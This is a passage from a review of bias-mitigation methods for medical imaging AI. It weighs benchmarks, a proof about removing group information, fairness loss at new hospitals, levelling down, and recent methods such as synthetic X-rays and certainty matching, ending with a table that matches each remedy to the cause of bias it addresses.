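*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) compared eleven methods on several kinds of medical image. None significantly improved fairness over ordinary training, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or a different one. The criterion for choosing the final model from a training run, such as overall AUC or the result for the worst-served group, noticeably affected fairness. A new method could therefore appear fairer than its competitors only because its final model was chosen by fairness and theirs by accuracy.

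These benchmarks give good reason not to expect one method to work everywhere. They are weaker evidence about amplification, because they compared accuracy and error rates between groups but didn't check whether the models exaggerated the group difference already in the labels.

### Why removing group information can be futile

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (ICLR 2025), Jones and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the disappointing results. Their proof, summarised in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, concerns methods such as adversarial training that make a model's internal features, R, independent of the patient's group, A.

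The proof starts from two properties that developers would want. A method is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. It is harmless if its features still contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label, Y, in the test data. With I for the information that one quantity gives about another, and X_Z and X_A for the signs of disease and the signs of group, the two properties are

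$$I_{\text{train}}(A;R_{\text{ordinary}})>I_{\text{train}}(A;R_{\text{fair}})=0$$

$$I_{\text{test}}(Y;R_{\text{fair}})=I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z,X_A)$$

An ideal model trained in the ordinary way keeps only information that helps it predict the label. If it kept group information, the signs of group must have helped predict the label in the training data, even once the signs of disease were known. For the fair model to lose nothing, the signs of group must add nothing in the test data. Both can be true only if the training and test data have different distributions. Otherwise, the fairness method either changes nothing or discards useful information.

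The earlier example of an ambiguous image, in which doctors failed to record a quarter of one group's cases, shows what this means for a benchmark. The model that could recognise the groups flagged only patients in the other group, while the model that could not flagged everyone. Which of them is more accurate depends on the test labels:

| Share of patients classified correctly | Model can tell the groups apart | Model cannot |
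|---|---|---|
| Judged by the doctors' labels | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| Judged by the true condition | 50% | 60% |

The better model would score worse on a benchmark that uses the doctors' labels. Removing group information can therefore help if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used, or that better test labels would reveal.

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of removing group information by introducing biases into the training data and using unbiased test data. They ran each comparison nine times, with three random starting points for each of the three sources of bias (presentation, prevalence and annotation). When the images clearly revealed the group, removing this information made the model more accurate for the disadvantaged group and barely changed its accuracy for the other, but it made the model substantially worse for both when the images revealed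 little about the group.

The results also varied greatly between the sources of bias, so high separability alone isn't enough reason to use the method. The datasets with the highest separability were again all chest X-rays. The proof assumes unlimited training data, so with a small dataset, hiding the group might still help by preventing a model from learning coincidences.

### Fairness lost at new hospitals

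Training and test data differ most often when a model is used at a new hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, first released as a preprint in 2023) examined chest, skin and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting demographic shortcuts narrowed the fairness gaps on data similar to the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on data from other sources.

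Setting separate thresholds for women and men can create a gap in detection rates when a model moves to a new hospital. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and at the first hospital sick women average 1.0 and sick men 0.5. With thresholds of 0.16 for women and −0.34 for men, the model detects 80% of the sick patients in each group. At a second hospital, different equipment raises the sick men's average to 1.0. With the same thresholds, the model now detects 80% of the sick women and 91% of the sick men. A shared threshold would not produce this gap, because both groups now have the same average.

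The study also found that models whose features contained less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. This fits Jones and colleagues' theory, since a link between race and disease at one hospital may be absent at another. But the finding is again only a correlation across models, and Gupta and colleagues' comparison of layers suggested the opposite.

*Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma* tested models that used health records from two medical centres. The model with the smallest differences between demographic groups combined logistic regressions trained on resampled data. It performed worse at the second centre, which had a different patient population. Black patients made up 21% of the glaucoma patients at the first centre and less than 3% at the second, while Asian patients made up 6.6% and 34%. With so few Black patients,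 data from the second centre could provide little evidence about whether the model was still fair to them.

In *Digital Technologies*, a University of Groningen teaching exercise, students consider whether a company in this position should keep distributing its model or halt it and build versions for individual hospitals, with external audits. Even without new versions, hospitals can check missed cases, false alarms and flag rates by group among their own patients before relying on a fairness result from elsewhere.

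### Levelling down and the replies to it

Suppose a model finds 90% of sick women and 70% of sick men. Developers could close the gap by making it find only 70% of the women. No man would benefit, and the model would miss 20 more of every 100 sick women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticised this outcome in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, arguing that fairness measures based on strict equality encourage it.

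Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained networks to redraw X-rays from the NIH collection so that the images no longer revealed a patient's sex or age. They compared a convolutional network, an older design, with one that used a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. They then trained disease classifiers on the edited images.

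The table gives the median over 15 labels. The first figure in each cell is the AUC for the worst-served group, and the second is the gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

| Training images | Age groups | Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.731, gap 0.052 | 0.760, gap 0.031 |
| Balanced by resampling | 0.737, gap 0.049 | 0.749, gap 0.030 |
| Edited by the transformer | 0.698, gap 0.053 | 0.746, gap 0.026 |
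| Edited by the convolutional network | 0.490, gap 0.019 | 0.486, gap 0.022 |

The convolutional network produced the smallest gaps in the table because its classifiers did no better than chance for any group. Their poor performance was probably due to a technical failure rather than to hiding sex, since a separate classifier could still identify sex in the edited images with an AUC of 0.996. The method's developers had reported much better results, with a worst-group AUC of 0.765 for age and a gap of 0.022.

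The transformer hid more information about sex and age, but it narrowed the gap between the sexes only slightly and did not narrow the gap between age groups. At its neutral setting, the AUC for recognising sex fell from 0.997 to 0.832, and for recognising age from 0.941 to 0.801. The average AUC for disease also fell, from 0.802 to 0.776 when the transformer hid sex and to 0.762 when it hid age.

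Stronger edits made men look like women and women look like men, which lowered the AUC for recognising sex to 0.02. Solomon and colleagues describe this as almost complete suppression, but a classifier that is nearly always wrong still reveals sex reliably, because anyone can reverse its answers.

To avoid levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of requiring equal performance. In the example above, a minimum of 80% would require the model to find more sick men, and developers would have no reason to let it miss more sick women. Worst-group training has a similar aim.

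A second reply is that faulty test labels sometimes create apparent losses, as with the ambiguous image. Researchers need better labels to distinguish these from real harm.

The objection also applies differently when a programme has a fixed number of places. If care-management software selects more Black patients, it must select fewer white ones. Some patients lose and others gain, which may be justified if those who gain are sicker. The objection is strongest for diagnosis, where finding one patient's disease seldom requires missing another's.

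### Recent methods that report gains for most groups

*From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) replaced the last layer of chest X-ray networks with XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The study used 112,105 images from CheXpert and 139,508 from MIMIC-CXR to predict four conditions. The new layer had about 20,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 8 million in the whole network.

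This method reduced the gaps by sex, age and race about as much as, or more than, methods that retrained the whole network, including reweighting, adversarial training and adding images for poorly served groups. The gaps shrank most when the researchers also used active learning, which repeatedly adds the images with the least certain predictions. They started with 15,000 images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds. The gaps also shrank on MIMIC-CXR, although the original network had been trained on CheXpert.

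This evidence is weaker because Mottez and colleagues mainly compared the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common the disease is. A model that scored patients at random would have an area equal to the prevalence. With the disease rates in their CheXpert data, such a model would show an average racial gap of 5.5 percentage points over the four conditions, compared with 8.7 points for the original network. Some of what they call bias may therefore reflect differences in prevalence between racial groups.

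Their figures for missed fluid around the lungs are easier to interpret. Among women with the condition, the share the model missed fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white patients and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black patients, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian patients. The largest gap shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0, mostly because the model improved for white women. However, the researchers say they chose thresholds to find more than 95% of cases, which does not match miss rates of around 15%.

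Synthetic patients can enlarge a scarce group without repeating the same few people. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ChexGen on about 960,000 X-rays with descriptions. ChexGen starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the image fits a written description, which can include the patient's age, sex and race.

In their MIMIC-CXR training data, 72.1% of patients were white, 23.5% Black and 4.4% Asian. The researchers generated images for the smaller groups until they were as large as the largest one, and retrained a disease classifier:

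| Groups compared | F1 score of the worst-served group | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.338 → 0.387 | 2.5 → 1.6 |
| Race | 0.321 → 0.394 | 2.9 → 1.2 |
| Age | 0.363 → 0.419 | 2.3 → 1.2 |

The published figures imply that the best-served groups improved too, for example from about 0.350 to 0.406 for race, so the method did not reduce disparities by making those groups worse off. But the training set also contained more images overall. In a separate test, adding synthetic images without targeting any group raised the average AUC from 78.0% to 80.1%, so the extra data alone could explain part of the improvement. Ji and colleagues did not report how the method's fairness compared with that of simply reweighting the real images.

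A generator also learns from existing records. If its training data include few Asian patients with a rare disease, its images of such patients may mostly combine signs it learned from other patients. If reports overlook disease in one group, the generator's "healthy" images of that group may show disease. Two radiologists disagreed about how well the images matched their descriptions, giving average scores of 1.41 and 0.49 on a scale from −2 to 2.

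A model may also be less certain about diagnoses for some groups than for others. *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in models that compare an image with written descriptions of possible diagnoses. For each training image, the researchers calculate how much better the correct description fits than the best-fitting wrong one. When the difference is near zero, a small change in the image could change the diagnosis.

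Their method, CMAC-MMD, adds a penalty when these scores are distributed differently between groups. If A_g is the set of scores in group g and P is the set of all pairs of groups, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{CMAC}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(g,g')\in P}\text{MMD}^2(A_g,A_{g'})$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between whole distributions, so the penalty still applies when two groups have the same average but different shares of uncertain cases. The method needs patients' demographic details only during training.

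A model can look fair by sex and by age separately and still fail one combination, such as women over 60, so the comparison used groups that combined traits. On 10,015 skin images, divided into six groups by age and sex, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of cases found fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On 10,000 eye images, divided into eight groups by age, sex and race, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

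*npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026. In August, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presented it as proof that AI can close the gap without losing accuracy, but acknowledged that a difference of 0.26 is still serious and an AUC of 0.72 is modest.

Chance also affects the gap between the best and worst of many groups. If a model's true detection rate were 80% in each of six groups, and each group had 20 sick test patients, the measured gap would still average about 23 percentage points. Equal certainty across groups can also be a doubtful aim. If a disease really is harder to detect in one group, the model's predictions for those patients should be less certain, and training it to be equally confident could hide a useful warning.

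*FairMed-VLM* also aligns a vision-language model's features across groups, separately for each diagnosis. Across six medical image datasets, average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, and the gap in flag rates between groups fell from 14.2 to 6.2 percentage points. Flag rates are closer to a measure of amplification than accuracy is, but the abstract does not give the gap in the labels. If true disease rates differed by ten points, for example, the new model's 6.2-point gap would understate the difference.

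### Matching a remedy to a cause

Hu and colleagues' small test on recorded interviews is still the best direct evidence on amplification. The postpartum depression study allows a rough comparison of flags with labels. In the table, "amplification" means that researchers published enough to compare the two gaps, and "accuracy gaps" includes differences in AUC, F1 scores or missed cases.

| Method | Cause it addresses | Cost | Strength of evidence | What studies measured |
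|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling groups | Under-representation, or a misleading link between group and label | Discards patients or repeats a few | Moderate; often as good as complex methods | Amplification in interviews; otherwise accuracy gaps |
| Reweighing | A misleading link between group and label | Erases true differences and spoils calibration | Moderate; results vary by dataset | Approximate amplification for postpartum depression; otherwise accuracy gaps |
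| Worst-group training | Rare combinations of group and label | May harm other groups | Weak; no consistent gain over balancing | Accuracy gaps |
| Adversarial training | A group shortcut that will be absent in use | Can discard useful information | Mixed; depends on the data | Mostly accuracy gaps |
| Editing sex or age out of images | The same shortcut | Less accurate diagnosis | Weak | Accuracy gaps |
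| Replacing the last layer | A poor decision rule built on good features | Cannot add missing signs of disease | Promising, but few studies | Accuracy gaps |
| Separate thresholds | Unequal flag rates or missed cases | More false alarms or missed cases; needs each patient's group | Strong at one site, weak at new ones | Mostly accuracy gaps |
| Separate models | Signs that differ between groups but are equally clear | Less data for each model | Weak; failed in two studies | Accuracy gaps |
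| Synthetic patients | Under-representation | May copy errors in the original records | Promising for X-rays | Amplification for mixed interview features; accuracy gaps for X-rays |
| Matching certainty | Less certain diagnoses for some groups | May hide real uncertainty | Promising, but one study | Accuracy gaps |
| Counterfactual subtraction | Direct use of sex | Can overcorrect | Weak; 47 test participants | Amplification |
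| Replacing the label | Label bias | The new label may also be biased | Strong for cost, weaker for diagnoses | Who was selected, and how ill they were |
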